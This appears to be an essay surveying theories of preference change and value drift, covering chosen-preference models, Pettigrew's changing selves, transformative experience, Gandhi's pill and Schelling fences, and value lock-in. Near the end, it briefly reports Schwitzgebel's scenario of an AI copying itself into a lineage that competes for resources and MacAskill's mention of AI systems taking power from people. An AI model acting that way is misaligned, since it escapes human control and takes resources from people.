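Watson contrasts two traditional views of how reason affects what people want. In David Hume's view, people use reason to find out what is true and how to satisfy their desires, but reason doesn't affect how they initially rank outcomes. In Plato's view, judging that something is good is itself motivating, so reason helps determine what a person wants in the first place. If a hunter gives up hunting after learning how much pain deer feel, a follower of Hume would say that he had always wanted to avoid causing pain and had now discovered how much he was causing. A follower of Plato could say that he had never cared about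 animals' pain before, and that he began to care because he came to see that it mattered.

Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines Becker and Stigler's thesis that tastes never change. In Bradley's simplest model, a person's preferences change only because they have new information. The second model also allows their initial beliefs to change, but holds their fundamental desires fixed. The third allows those desires to change too.

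Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's approach with Sven Ove Hansson's and describes both as ways of keeping preferences consistent after some have changed. He criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and says it leaves out an important way in which preferences change. Even a perfect model of this kind would leave the philosophical question open. It could show how the hunter should adjust his other preferences once he cared about deer, but a follower of Hume could accept that and still deny that anything he had learned justified his coming to care about them.

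Hume's view is harder to defend when people discover options they had never thought of. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action define all possible states and actions in advance, and let preferences change only when beliefs do. They argue that preferences can also change when people discover unforeseen possibilities. Someone who has never heard of donating a kidney to a stranger has no ranking of that option. After reading about people who have done it, she may come to care about doing it for its own sake. A follower of Hume can reply that this person already cared about strangers' lives.

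One can nearly always make that kind of reply by suggesting a deeper preference that stayed the same, so it can be as ad hoc as Stigler and Becker's account of constant tastes. One contributor to the discussion of Marian's case suggests that people have a fundamental wish for their values to be consistent. The response was that a person could want consistency for its own sake and later decide that it doesn't matter.

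Hume's view seems most plausible for tastes, such as a liking for olives, which can't be right or wrong. It is less plausible for moral changes, because people often say afterward that they used to be mistaken, and they can explain why. But people who have fallen under the influence of a charismatic preacher say this too, so such testimony doesn't settle whether the earlier values were mistaken.

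The disagreement affects how far a sensible person should go to protect their values. Gandhi can refuse the pill without hesitation because it would make him want to kill whether or not killing was ever justified. But suppose someone instead offers him an argument that killing is sometimes right. If learning can't justify a change in final preferences, he has the same reason to avoid an argument that would change his as he has to refuse the pill. But if learning can justify such a change, he might be protecting a mistake by refusing to listen.

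## How to choose when the choice changes the chooser

Gandhi judges his pill only by what he wants now, but people don't always decide this way. A couple who hate broken nights may still have a baby because they expect to love it. They give some weight to preferences they don't have yet and would acquire only by having the baby.

### A novelist and a pill

The numbers in this illustration are invented. By her present preferences, a novelist rates a life of writing at 10 and a life of gardening at 4. A pill would make her rate gardening at 12, and she would then give up writing for it. She gives her present preferences a weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − w, to the preferences she would have after the choice. If she takes the pill, her life scores:

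4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

If she refuses the pill, her preferences stay the same, so her life scores 10 whatever weight w she gives her present preferences. She therefore takes the pill only if w is below 0.25. Even if she gave her later preferences twice the weight of her present ones (w = 1/3), she would refuse, because she would lose 6 points by her present preferences and gain only 2 by her later ones.

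The novelist protects her preferences just as Gandhi does when w is 1, and behaves like the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model when w is 0.

An antidote would make little difference. If the pill also lowered her rating of writing to 3, then as a gardener she would score a return to writing at 3w + 10(1 − w), which is at most 10. She would already rate her life at 12, so she would not take the antidote at any value of w.

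### Why mixed outlooks tend not to last

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of this kind of weighing. People in the model adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A worldview can be pure, such as the writer's or the gardener's, or a mixture of the two. In each period a person chooses what to do and which worldview to have next, and can change worldviews without penalty. People can predict what their later selves will choose but can't bind them.

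The person scores each future activity as the novelist does:

w × (its rating by the present worldview) + (1 − w) × (its rating by the worldview held at the time)

They then add up the scores, counting distant periods less. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets w "mindset flexibility". A flexible person has a low w, so they care more about how they will see things later.

In the novelist's case, each pure worldview rates its own way of life more highly than the other worldview does. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people in this position move to one of the two pure worldviews in a single step and stay there. Suppose that a woman's outlook is 70% the writer's and 30% the gardener's. She rates writing at 7.9 and gardening at 6.4. If w is 0.5, she can compare three futures:

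- Keeping her mixed outlook and writing scores 7.9.
- Becoming wholly a writer scores 0.5 × 7.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.95.
- Becoming wholly a gardener scores 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.2.

She becomes a gardener, although today she would rather write. Her mixed outlook does worse than both pure ones because someone with divided loyalties enjoys either life less than someone fully committed to it. At this value of w, the tipping point is an outlook that is about 73% the writer's, and anyone above it becomes wholly a writer.

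Bernheim and colleagues prove that if a temporary obstacle to an activity lasts long enough, the person it blocks will adopt the other worldview and keep it after the obstacle is gone. Suppose the original novelist has a w of 0.5 and counts each year 90% as much as the one before. She would refuse the pill while she was free to write, but a five-year ban on writing would make her take it. When the ban ended, she would no longer want to write, having deliberately acquired an adaptive preference.

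### A change accepted in stages

The prediction is different if the pill would also make the novelist enjoy writing more. Suppose that with the gardener's outlook, the novelist would rate writing at 11 and gardening at 12, and so would enjoy both lives more than with the writer's outlook. Bernheim and colleagues call such a worldview happiness-dominant. They prove that people who give their later preferences any weight will end up with it, though often gradually.

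With a w of 0.5, the novelist would still refuse to become a gardener at once, because that scores 8 and staying as she is scores 10. But she could take a weaker pill that made her outlook partly a gardener's, and she would go on writing and enjoy it more. Under the formula in the proof, with each year again counting 90% as much as the one before, she first moves to an outlook that is only about 37% the writer's. She then writes for 37 years, shifting slightly further toward the gardener's outlook each year, before giving up writing for good. She foresees all of this at the start and accepts it because the first year of gardening is so distant that it counts for only about 2% as much as next year.

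Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone with a pure worldview will keep it if they are inflexible enough and no other worldview would let them get more out of the same life. The original novelist meets the second condition because as a gardener she would rate writing at only 3, and she keeps her worldview at any w above 0.25. But if another outlook would let her enjoy her own work more, inflexibility only delays the change.

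### When a compromise survives

Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that inflexible people would always end up with a pure worldview, however many worldviews and activities were available. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, disproved this with a simple example. It has two worldviews, which one can think of as devout and secular. Each rates its own way of life at 1, the other's at −3, and a compromise between them at 0. A woman with an evenly mixed outlook rates either extreme at −1, so converting to one of them scores:

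−1 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 2w

The compromise scores 0. If w is above 0.5, she keeps the compromise forever, even though she could adopt either pure worldview without penalty. Her outlook may still shift a little, but neither worldview ever makes up more than three quarters of it.

This result depends on both worldviews giving the compromise exactly the same rating. Liu also proves that if every activity has one worldview that rates it highest, people always approach a pure worldview in the end, however flexible they are, as long as the model has a steady solution. Exact ties must be rare in life, but Liu shows that with a near tie, the chance that a person abandons the compromise within any fixed period can be very small. Someone whose two worldviews rate it almost equally could easily keep to it for the rest of their life.

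In this model, when preferences are easy to change, mixed values become less stable because people replace them with purer ones. But someone with a pure worldview often has no reason to leave it. The proofs can't show how flexible real people are, and they assume that people can foresee exactly how much they would enjoy a life they have never led.

### Counting past and future selves

Bernheim and colleagues describe what people with a given flexibility would do, while the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what they should do. He began with his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends more than he expected to value time with a child, but he had seen friends reverse that order after becoming parents.

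Pettigrew thinks relying only on present values would be parochial, because people would have no way to escape the values they happen to have. It would sometimes also be silly. In his example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love the trip today but would probably hate it at ninety, so he shouldn't buy it. On Stigler and Becker's view, Erik wants physical enjoyment all along, and Pettigrew agrees in this case.

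Pettigrew rejects the general rule of scoring each moment of a life by the preferences the person has at that moment, which for the novelist would mean setting w at 0. He thinks the rule makes changing one's values too easy. He imagines Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She cares only slightly more about conformity than about self-direction, so the conservation job suits her fairly well. If she joined the police, she would come to care much more about conformity, and the job would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Under the rule, she should join the police, however much she would have to change. Pettigrew doubts that someone really values a thing if they would give it up for any small gain of this kind.

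The rule also ignores what people want for other times in their lives. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Chinara, wants to have written a novel. She doesn't much want to write one, and she expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, but Pettigrew thinks it would still be reasonable for her to write the novel.

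His own proposal is that a person should combine the ratings of all their selves, past, present and future, much as a committee might combine the views of its members. Each self rates the whole outcome, which allows the Chinara who is halfway through the novel to value its completion. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, writes the result as a weighted sum:

overall utility = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ

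Here u₁ is how much the first self values the outcome, β₁ is the weight that self receives, and so on. Suppose the novelist's younger self would have rated gardening 2 and writing 10. If she gives weights of 0.2 to her past self, 0.5 to her present self and 0.3 to her later self, taking the pill scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6, and she refuses. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it scores 10.2, and she accepts.

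### Setting the weights

The answer depends on the weights. Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on them, but he argues that some choices of weights are more reasonable than others. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes two of his suggestions. One is that people should give more weight to selves to whom they are more psychologically connected, meaning that they share more memories, intentions and values. The other is that people should give some weight to a past self whose sacrifices they now benefit from. For example, a pianist who no longer cares for music might owe something to the teenage self who practised four hours a day.

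Burri objects that Pettigrew's theory gives people little guidance, using Pettigrew's example of Fernando. Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money to charity, and connectedness supports this because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow for that too, but if it can accommodate either verdict, the answer depends mostly on how the weights are chosen.

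Giving more weight to similar selves would protect people's values against large changes, because a self transformed by a pill would count for little. This worries Pettigrew himself, who thinks something would have gone wrong if someone decided against adopting a child only because a parent's values are so unlike their present ones.

The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because a young person has many future selves. Suppose the novelist expects to live another forty years and gives each year's self only a tenth of the weight she gives her present self. Together, those future selves still have four times the weight of her present self, so w is 0.2 and she takes the pill. To keep writing, she would need to discount her later selves more steeply or count them as one.

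### Whether 10 and 12 belong on the same scale

All these calculations assume that the gardener's 12 is more than the writer's 10. That is hard to establish, because the two numbers come from different sets of preferences. Economists usually measure how much someone values things by offering them gambles, a method due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains the method with three outcomes. The best has a value of 10 and the worst has a value of 0. If a person is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a value of 7.5.

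This works within one set of preferences, but someone chose what counts as a 0 and a 10. The method doesn't show whether a point on the gardener's scale is worth the same as a point on the writer's. The table shows how different exchange rates between the two scales affect the original choice.

| Value of one gardener's point in writer's points | Gardening after the pill | When the novelist takes the pill |
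|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Never |
| 1 | 12 | If w is below 0.25 |
| 2 | 24 | If w is below 0.7 |

The same difficulty affects the theory of chosen preferences. Liu points out that comparing ratings across worldviews is a substantive assumption of the model. Rescaling all the ratings together doesn't change anyone's choices, but adding a few points to one worldview alone may change them.

A natural remedy is to look for something the pill doesn't change. If the novelist minds a toothache exactly as much after the pill as before, the difference in value between having one and not having one could serve as a common unit. This might work for a pill that affected only her interest in gardening, but it would be less reliable for one that made her calmer about everything, including toothaches.

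Randell argues that gambles may also fail to measure the value of some life-changing experiences. The method assumes that a chance of an outcome matters only because of the outcome itself, but a mountaineer may value a climb partly because it is dangerous. Randell thinks becoming a parent or a teacher can be similar, because the risk of turning into someone you would now dislike is part of the experience's value. This is more convincing for mountaineering than for most careers, since few new teachers would value the risk of becoming cynical. If change were easy and reversible, such risks would be smaller and the objection might matter less, though people who value the risk would lose something.

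### Weights that change too

The novelist's w is a fact about her, so a pill or a persuasive friend might change it. If her w is 0.5, she won't knowingly take something that lowers it to 0.2, because she can foresee that she would then become a gardener, which she currently scores at 8. This is another case of goal preservation, and it fails in the same way if she doesn't see the threat. For instance, a course that promised to make her more open-minded might lower her w without her noticing.

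Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who can choose their own flexibility, in the case where one worldview is happiness-dominant. As long as the person intends to keep their old way of life in the next period, they make their next self as inflexible as possible. The novelist would do this to stop that self from hurrying into gardening. So people who could easily edit their flexibility might become more stubborn, though in this model that would only postpone the change.

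Second-order desires face a similar problem. Pettigrew notes that they might seem a good way to set the weights, since a person could give more weight to the selves they would like to become. But someone who now approves of putting friends before family may, after adopting a child, approve of putting family first. Deferring to their present second-order desires would then favour their present values again.

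### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

The novelist knows that she will rate gardening at 12. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't have such knowledge. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what they are like only by having them. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. Others are personally transformative, because they change what the person values. Having a child can be both, and so can a religious conversion. Paul argues that such choices defeat the usual method of decision-making:

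1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must assign a value to each possible outcome.
2. How much they value a new kind of life depends largely on what living it is like for them.
3. They can't know this until they have lived it.
4. By that time, they may also have different values from the ones they chose with.

Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Every vampire you know recommends it, but they are judging it by the preferences they have as vampires.

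Pettigrew replies that decision theory already handles ignorance with probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how much they will value being a parent can assign a probability to each possibility. If 70% of people like them value it highly, they can start with a 70% probability that they will too. Suppose the pill makes 70% of novelists rate gardening at 12 and the rest rate it at 5. The expected rating for gardening is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9. The novelist should then keep writing even if she cares only about her later preferences.

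Paul thinks that relying on statistics about others makes a decision inauthentic, because the person is no longer choosing from their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the person is using other people as evidence about themselves. They would stop relying on the statistics if they learned that the people surveyed were unlike them in every other respect. Someone who was just following the majority would not. This seems to answer the charge of inauthenticity. Krister Bykvist, reviewing Paul's book, adds that people can compare parts of a new experience with things they already know. Someone who has never had a child may know a good deal about tiredness and caring for someone helpless.

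Neither reply removes the difficulty with the vampires. If a pill makes people love gardening, a survey of its users will find contented gardeners and accurately predict the novelist's later ratings. But she can't learn from it how much those ratings should count. The first people to try a new kind of self-alteration would have no survey to consult.

If preference changes were easy to make and reverse, that would help with one half of Paul's problem, which is not knowing what the new life would be like. The novelist could be a gardener for a month, take the antidote, and remember roughly what it was like. She would have to arrange the antidote beforehand, perhaps so that it took effect automatically, because as a gardener she would not want it. Even with those memories, she would still not know whether to judge that month as the writer or as the gardener.

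Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. She calls the value of finding out "revelation". A woman could rationally have a child because she wants to make that discovery, or remain childless because she doesn't, without pretending to know how happy she would be. The columnist David Brooks objected that this puts personal desires ahead of becoming a better person. Revelation is also a poor guide to which discovery to make, since becoming a gardener and becoming a gambler would both be revealing.

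Of all these accounts, Paul's probably protects values the least when preferences are easy to change. Few people can have a child more than a handful of times, which limits how often they can choose it for the sake of discovery. If many different pills could each change a person's preferences, someone who chose for the sake of discovery would have a new reason to change every day, at least until a pill reduced their curiosity.

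### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a similar problem in *Big Decisions* (2006), before Paul did. In her sense, a big decision transforms the person who makes it and can't be undone. The person knows both things when they decide, and the option they rejected continues to haunt them. Examples include marrying, emigrating and leaving a religion. She calls this kind of decision "opting" and doubts that people can make it on rational grounds, because their standards of what is rational to want differ before and after the decision.

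She describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He now approved of the person he had disapproved of becoming. She sees no obvious way to say whether he opted correctly.

Pettigrew attributes to Ullmann-Margalit something close to the view that people should follow their second-order desires when a choice will change their preferences. That advice works for his character Giang, who values seriousness, wishes he valued it a little less, and could become more playful by spending time with a witty friend. But it fails for the boring father, whose second-order desires changed along with his other desires.

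If people could easily reverse a change of preferences, fewer decisions would be big ones in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and her account suggests that values would then become less stable. People agonise over emigrating because they may never be able to return to their old life, but they might give much less thought to taking a pill with an antidote. Yet if, like the novelist, they never wanted the antidote, the change would have the consequences of a big decision even though it hadn't felt like one.

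### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard thinks that this way of presenting the problem gives too much importance to the moment of decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people usually acquire new values through long effort rather than by a single decision, and grasp the value a little better as they go. For example, a student signs up for a classical music class because she suspects the music has something in it that she can't yet hear. To get through a long symphony, she may promise herself some chocolate at the end.

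The student needs the class because she doesn't yet love the music, but she wants more than the chocolate, which she could buy without taking the class. Callard calls her unusual reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better reason she hopes to have later. The student knows that she doesn't yet understand the music well enough, and she treats the more appreciative listener she is trying to become as the better judge.

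The student relies on a partial understanding of the value and can check her progress against it. This differs from giving a later self some fixed weight, because she doesn't defer to every self she might become. If the class left her with a passion for arranging concert tickets by colour, she would think it had gone wrong. The novelist could approach gardening the same way, by spending Sundays on a friend's allotment, beginning to notice the soil, and finding out whether the interest grew.

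Callard's account has its own difficulty, because someone can also work gradually towards a bad value. A charismatic preacher's followers may feel that they understand the teaching better every month.

On Callard's account, values can change a great deal, but slowly and in a direction the person has some reason to choose. Easy self-alteration would remove the slowness. A pill that made the student adore symphonies overnight would skip the work that was supposed to teach her what was good about them, so an aspirant has a reason to refuse it. She might still accept a drug that only relieved her boredom for an hour so she could listen properly, much as a drinker can use semaglutide to act on his existing wish to drink less. But if she kept finding symphonies dull, the stronger pill would be very tempting, and after taking it she would feel sure that she had been right about the music.

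## How small approved changes add up

The novelist who became a gardener over 37 years knew from the start where she would end up, but people who change a little at a time usually don't. They may approve of each change when they make it and still end up with values they would have refused at the beginning. Cumulative change that nobody chose as a whole is usually called value drift.

Suppose a woman starts at 0 on a scale where 0 means she would never lie and 100 means she sees nothing wrong with lying. She will accept any change of up to 5 points from her current position, because a difference that small hardly matters to her. She moves to 5, then to 10, and after 20 moves she is at 100. At the start she would have refused to go even to 6 in one move, so her approval of all 20 steps doesn't amount to approval of the result.

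Steps that look harmless can add up to a bad outcome even when a person's preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. At the top he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stayed at 0.

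Unlike the self-torturer, who would at least know that something had gone wrong, the woman at 100 sees nothing to regret because she no longer minds lying.

### Gandhi's pill in small doses

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but he accepts this one. Someone 99% as reluctant as he is would be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by donating the money.

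Gandhi might be willing to take five pills that each lower his commitment to pacifism by one percentage point, if he is sure that he would still live as a pacifist at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. If he also tolerates a 5-point drop from where he stands, he will go down to 90%. The Gandhi at 90% will go down to 85%, and so on until he is a murderer.

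Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but he would give up a million dollars to prevent a change that almost nobody would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the "Schelling point", an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line.

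### When a limit holds

The Gandhi at 95% would prefer a limit of 90%. He will keep to the old one only if he expects to lose more by breaking it than he would gain. Five more pills would bring him $5 million, so he would keep to it if he stood to lose possessions he valued at more than that. The pills must also not change whatever makes the penalty effective. If they made him care less about keeping promises, his oath would weaken with every dose.

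A person can also give up the ability to decide later. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This works whatever the person later wants, but it would also stop them from changing for a good reason.

Some limits are easier to keep because they are easy to recognise. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. Ten more minutes seem harmless at midnight and just as harmless at 12:10. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can tell himself that he will probably play all night if he goes past it. At 12:01 it is much harder to find another convincing place to stop. Moral traits have few such landmarks, and nobody can measure when their pacifism has fallen to 95%. This is a practical reason to refuse even the first pill, because taking none is the only limit that anyone can check.

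Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person needs a penalty, or even a plan, to stop in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman thinks people generally have reason to stick to a sensible plan, and should consider how they will see things at the end of it. On his view, if the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 10, he should stop there, because he would regret where he ended up if he kept revising the plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the self-torturer needn't choose a stopping point beforehand. He only has to pass up a small gain at some point before it is too late, as someone with a memo to finish has to stop browsing the web in time.

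Bratman relies on later regret, and Tenenbaum and Raffman rely on a goal that the person has throughout. Gandhi can't count on either, because after 50 pills he would be glad he hadn't stopped at five and would care only half as much about not killing. He therefore needs an enforced limit more than the self-torturer does.

Perfect foresight could replace the oath, though. Suppose that Gandhi takes a pill whenever he expects to end up no more than 5 points below his current level, and that he knows his later selves will do the same. At 5% or lower, he would keep taking pills until he reached 0. At 6%, he would stop, because one more pill would lead to 0, which is 6 points down. For the same reason, he would stop at every higher multiple of 6, up to 96%. Starting from 100%, he would therefore take four pills. But if he took a fifth by mistake, he would continue to 90%. He would also have to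 know exactly how much change each later self would tolerate, which nobody knows about themselves.

### The arithmetic of drift

In these examples every step goes the same way. If the direction varies, the steps partly cancel out. Imagine that a coin toss moves a man's concern for security up or down by 1 point each year. From a position x, he goes to x + 1 or x − 1, and the average of the two squared distances is x² + 1. His squared distance from where he started therefore grows by 1 a year on average, which gives:

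typical distance = size of step × √(number of steps)

After 100 steps of size 1, the typical distance is 10. Halving the step size reduces it to 5, but it still reaches 10 after 400 steps, so smaller steps only delay the divergence.

A pull towards the starting point does limit the drift. Suppose the man moves 10% of the way back to the start before each step. This shrinks his squared distance to 81% of what it was, and the step then adds 1 on average. His average squared distance V settles where V = 0.81V + 1, at about 5.3, so his typical distance stays near 2.3 however many steps he takes.

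| What happens at each step | Typical distance after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| He moves 1 point, up or down with equal chance | 10 | 100 |
| He moves half a point, up or down with equal chance | 5 | 50 |
| He keeps 99% of his distance, then moves 1 point | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| He keeps 90% of his distance, then moves 1 point | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| He moves 1 point, with a 60% chance of going up | 22 | 2,002 |

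A slight preference for one direction takes the man much further than chance does. Even a weak pull eventually limits drift, but only if it is towards a fixed point. If he were pulled only towards his average position over the last ten years, that average would move with him, and he would wander more slowly but without limit.

### Dearnaley's argument

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that human values would wander in this way if people could easily alter them. He thinks values change slowly today because culture varies around a shared genetic inheritance that is nearly constant. Gene editing, drugs, brain implants and highly persuasive media would make both genes and culture easy to change. People would use these methods, often for good reasons such as making themselves less prone to dehumanise their enemies. The altered people would then choose the next alterations.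 Dearnaley sets this in a future where AI systems do what people want and also influence what they want, so human wants and AI behaviour affect each other.

A feedback loop of this kind could settle down, swing back and forth, or run away in one direction. Dearnaley guesses that values would instead follow something like a random walk, driven by fads and short-term convenience. He estimates that human values vary along perhaps a billion dimensions, so they would be unlikely to return to where they started. A majority might approve of each step, even after careful thought, while people at the start would have rejected everything beyond some early point. He puts the chance of this at roughly 50%, which he calls an informed guess.

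He is right that a walk in many dimensions tends not to return. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its start, but on a three-dimensional grid only about a third of walks ever do, and the share falls as dimensions are added. Having many dimensions also makes drift less alarming in one respect. A million steps of size 1 would take someone a distance of about 1,000, but if those steps were spread evenly over a billion dimensions, the typical change in each would be only about 0.03. People would lose everything they now care about only if the drift were concentrated in the dimensions that matter to them.

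### Whether the walk has a direction

People prefer some changes to themselves over others. Gander and Wagner's participants mostly wanted more self-regulation, zest and hope, and most people in other surveys wanted to worry less. If many people made the same changes, their values would at first move much faster than if each change went in a random direction. But this movement can end when people reach their goal, because someone who wants to be less anxious has little reason to continue once they are calm.

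If the same participants got the changes they wished for, they would become more alike in most strengths but less alike in spirituality. Such divergence compounds, so if someone's distance from the average grew by 10% at each step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. Dearnaley mentions a similar danger, in which people compete to be holier than one another.

The theory of chosen preferences predicts that people usually change a great deal as they move towards a pure worldview, and then stay there.

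Dearnaley thinks that values have moved in a fairly consistent direction for several centuries, towards more equality, less religion and concern for a wider range of people. He sees this as a useful response to new technology and economic conditions. If values mostly follow circumstances, they should change only as much as circumstances do. He worries that making values easy to alter would weaken this link. In his example, people decide for no good reason that everyone should love blue cheese. Today the fashion would pass, but with gene editing, people could give themselves and their children an inborn love of it, which would last until somebody edited it again.

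### What might pull values back

Biology currently pulls each generation back towards some of the same preferences. Children are born hungry and attached to the people who care for them, whatever their parents' generation valued. Methods that wear off leave this pull in place, as when Mr. B. went back to the Rolling Stones each time his stimulators stopped. Permanent changes that children inherit would not preserve it.

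People also pull one another's values towards the group's average, which protects the group against individual whims much better than against shared ones. Suppose 100 people each take random steps of size 1 while this pull keeps them close together. The average still drifts, but because their steps mostly cancel out, it moves by only about 0.1 at a time and needs 10,000 steps to drift as far as one person alone would in 100. If a fashion moves everyone the same way at once, nothing cancels, and the group drifts as fast as one person would.

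Existing surveys provide little evidence of how strong these pulls are. A weak pull that reduced each person's distance from its target by about 2% a year would explain the stability of the Dutch panel after correction for measurement error. So would a random walk with no pull, if the true differences between people grew by a quarter over the 12 years. Researchers could look for such growth, but even a clear result would describe people who couldn't easily change their own preferences.

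Argument might also draw people back, if some values are easier to defend than others whatever values people start with. But it can lead them away too. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagines seven successive versions of himself. The first wants to be more altruistic. Later versions extend their concern to animals and then to all living things. Because the line between living and non-living things is unclear, they go on to include art and beauty, and finally everything that exists. The seventh is troubled that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out all life and leave the remaining objects in peace.

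### Whether people would see it coming

Armstrong doesn't think this path is inevitable. He argues that anyone who can see where it leads has a reason to change course, even if that means giving up something that sounds good, such as greater altruism or more knowledge. Commenters on the essay objected that several steps rest on bad reasoning. They argued that a vague boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make a rock as important as a dog, and that a more intelligent Armstrong ought to notice that.

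People who foresee where a change will lead can also block changes that should happen. One commenter compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next. The man would have correctly predicted that women would gain rights, but his objection to that would have rested on false beliefs.

People don't always stop, even when they foresee the result. The novelist foresaw that she would give up writing and accepted it because it was far away. A society that cared little about the distant future might do the same.

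One of Dearnaley's critics, citing goal preservation, thinks people would object in time, lock in their final preferences and let only their instrumental ones change. Dearnaley replies that people often can't tell the two apart and don't automatically protect their final preferences. Hunger feels like wanting food for its own sake, yet people pay hundreds of dollars a month for drugs that weaken it. The critic answers that people take these drugs to be healthier or slimmer, so they are only trading one thing they want for another. Dearnaley's stronger example is the Christian who wants to become a better Christian for its own sake, and so wants their final preferences to change.

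Another critic asks why values would keep changing. If people altered them only to remove inconsistencies, they would stop once none were left. Dearnaley answers that much cultural change has no such purpose, as when skirts are short one year and long the next. This seems right about skirts, but it doesn't show that people would treat honesty or love for their children the same way. He makes a strong case that nothing guarantees a pull once people can edit their biology, but a much weaker case that the remaining changes would be close to random.

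### Values that spread because they spread

A population's values can change without anyone altering their own. Suppose 1 person in 100 holds a value that leads people to have 10% more descendants per generation, and children keep their parents' values. After 49 generations, most people will hold it, even if the rest dislike the result. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, show the opposite effect. They could grow only by attracting converts and taking in children, and they have almost died out.

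Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, argues that competition would return even in a world where technology could provide almost anything instantly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked what people would live for in such a world. Schwitzgebel replies that evolution requires only heritable traits that affect reproduction rates. An advanced AI system could start a lineage by copying itself and binding its copies to a stable design. If the copies multiplied faster than they died, the lineage would grow exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproduction would have to compete with it for resources. Those resources would be limited even if the lineage's descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at nearly the speed of light.

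Schwitzgebel asks whether anything would be left to strive for and says little about values, so the idea that selection would shape values too is an inference. Selection can shape values only if they pass from one generation to the next and affect how fast their holders multiply. Easy self-alteration weakens the first condition, because children could discard the values they inherited. Parents who could permanently set their children's values would restore it. But making sure that every descendant agrees with you takes time and caution, so people who cared less about this might spread faster.

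Someone with unpopular values could compete as hard as everyone else and act on those values later, but only if the values survive the years of competing. Selection would not necessarily favour ruthless people, though. Schwitzgebel points out that evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour benevolence, loyalty or artistic taste. In the random walk, selection is a pull towards whichever values spread best, and these may be far from what people care about now.

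To prevent this, someone would have to restrain the competition. According to Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the philosopher William MacAskill wants civilisation to have enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson notes that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so it couldn't make anything permanent. A more pressing problem is that a power able to stop others from spreading their values could also lock in its own.

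### Fixing values too early

Individuals might make their own values permanent even without any central power. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill expects people will probably be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of their faith, and an extremist might choose an irrevocable preference for one political party. If they also lived indefinitely, or passed their values on perfectly, those values could last as long as civilisation.

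People may want to fix their values permanently to preserve their current goals, or because they fear drift or manipulation. But they could then no longer correct a mistake. If a slave owner in 1750 had fixed his family's values, his descendants today would still see nothing wrong with slavery, and no argument could change their minds.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill roughly estimates how much of the future's value may be settled this century. He expects its variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third. Because variance is a squared quantity, this would shrink the typical spread of outcomes by about 18%. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. The estimate is one person's judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he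 has in mind will happen.

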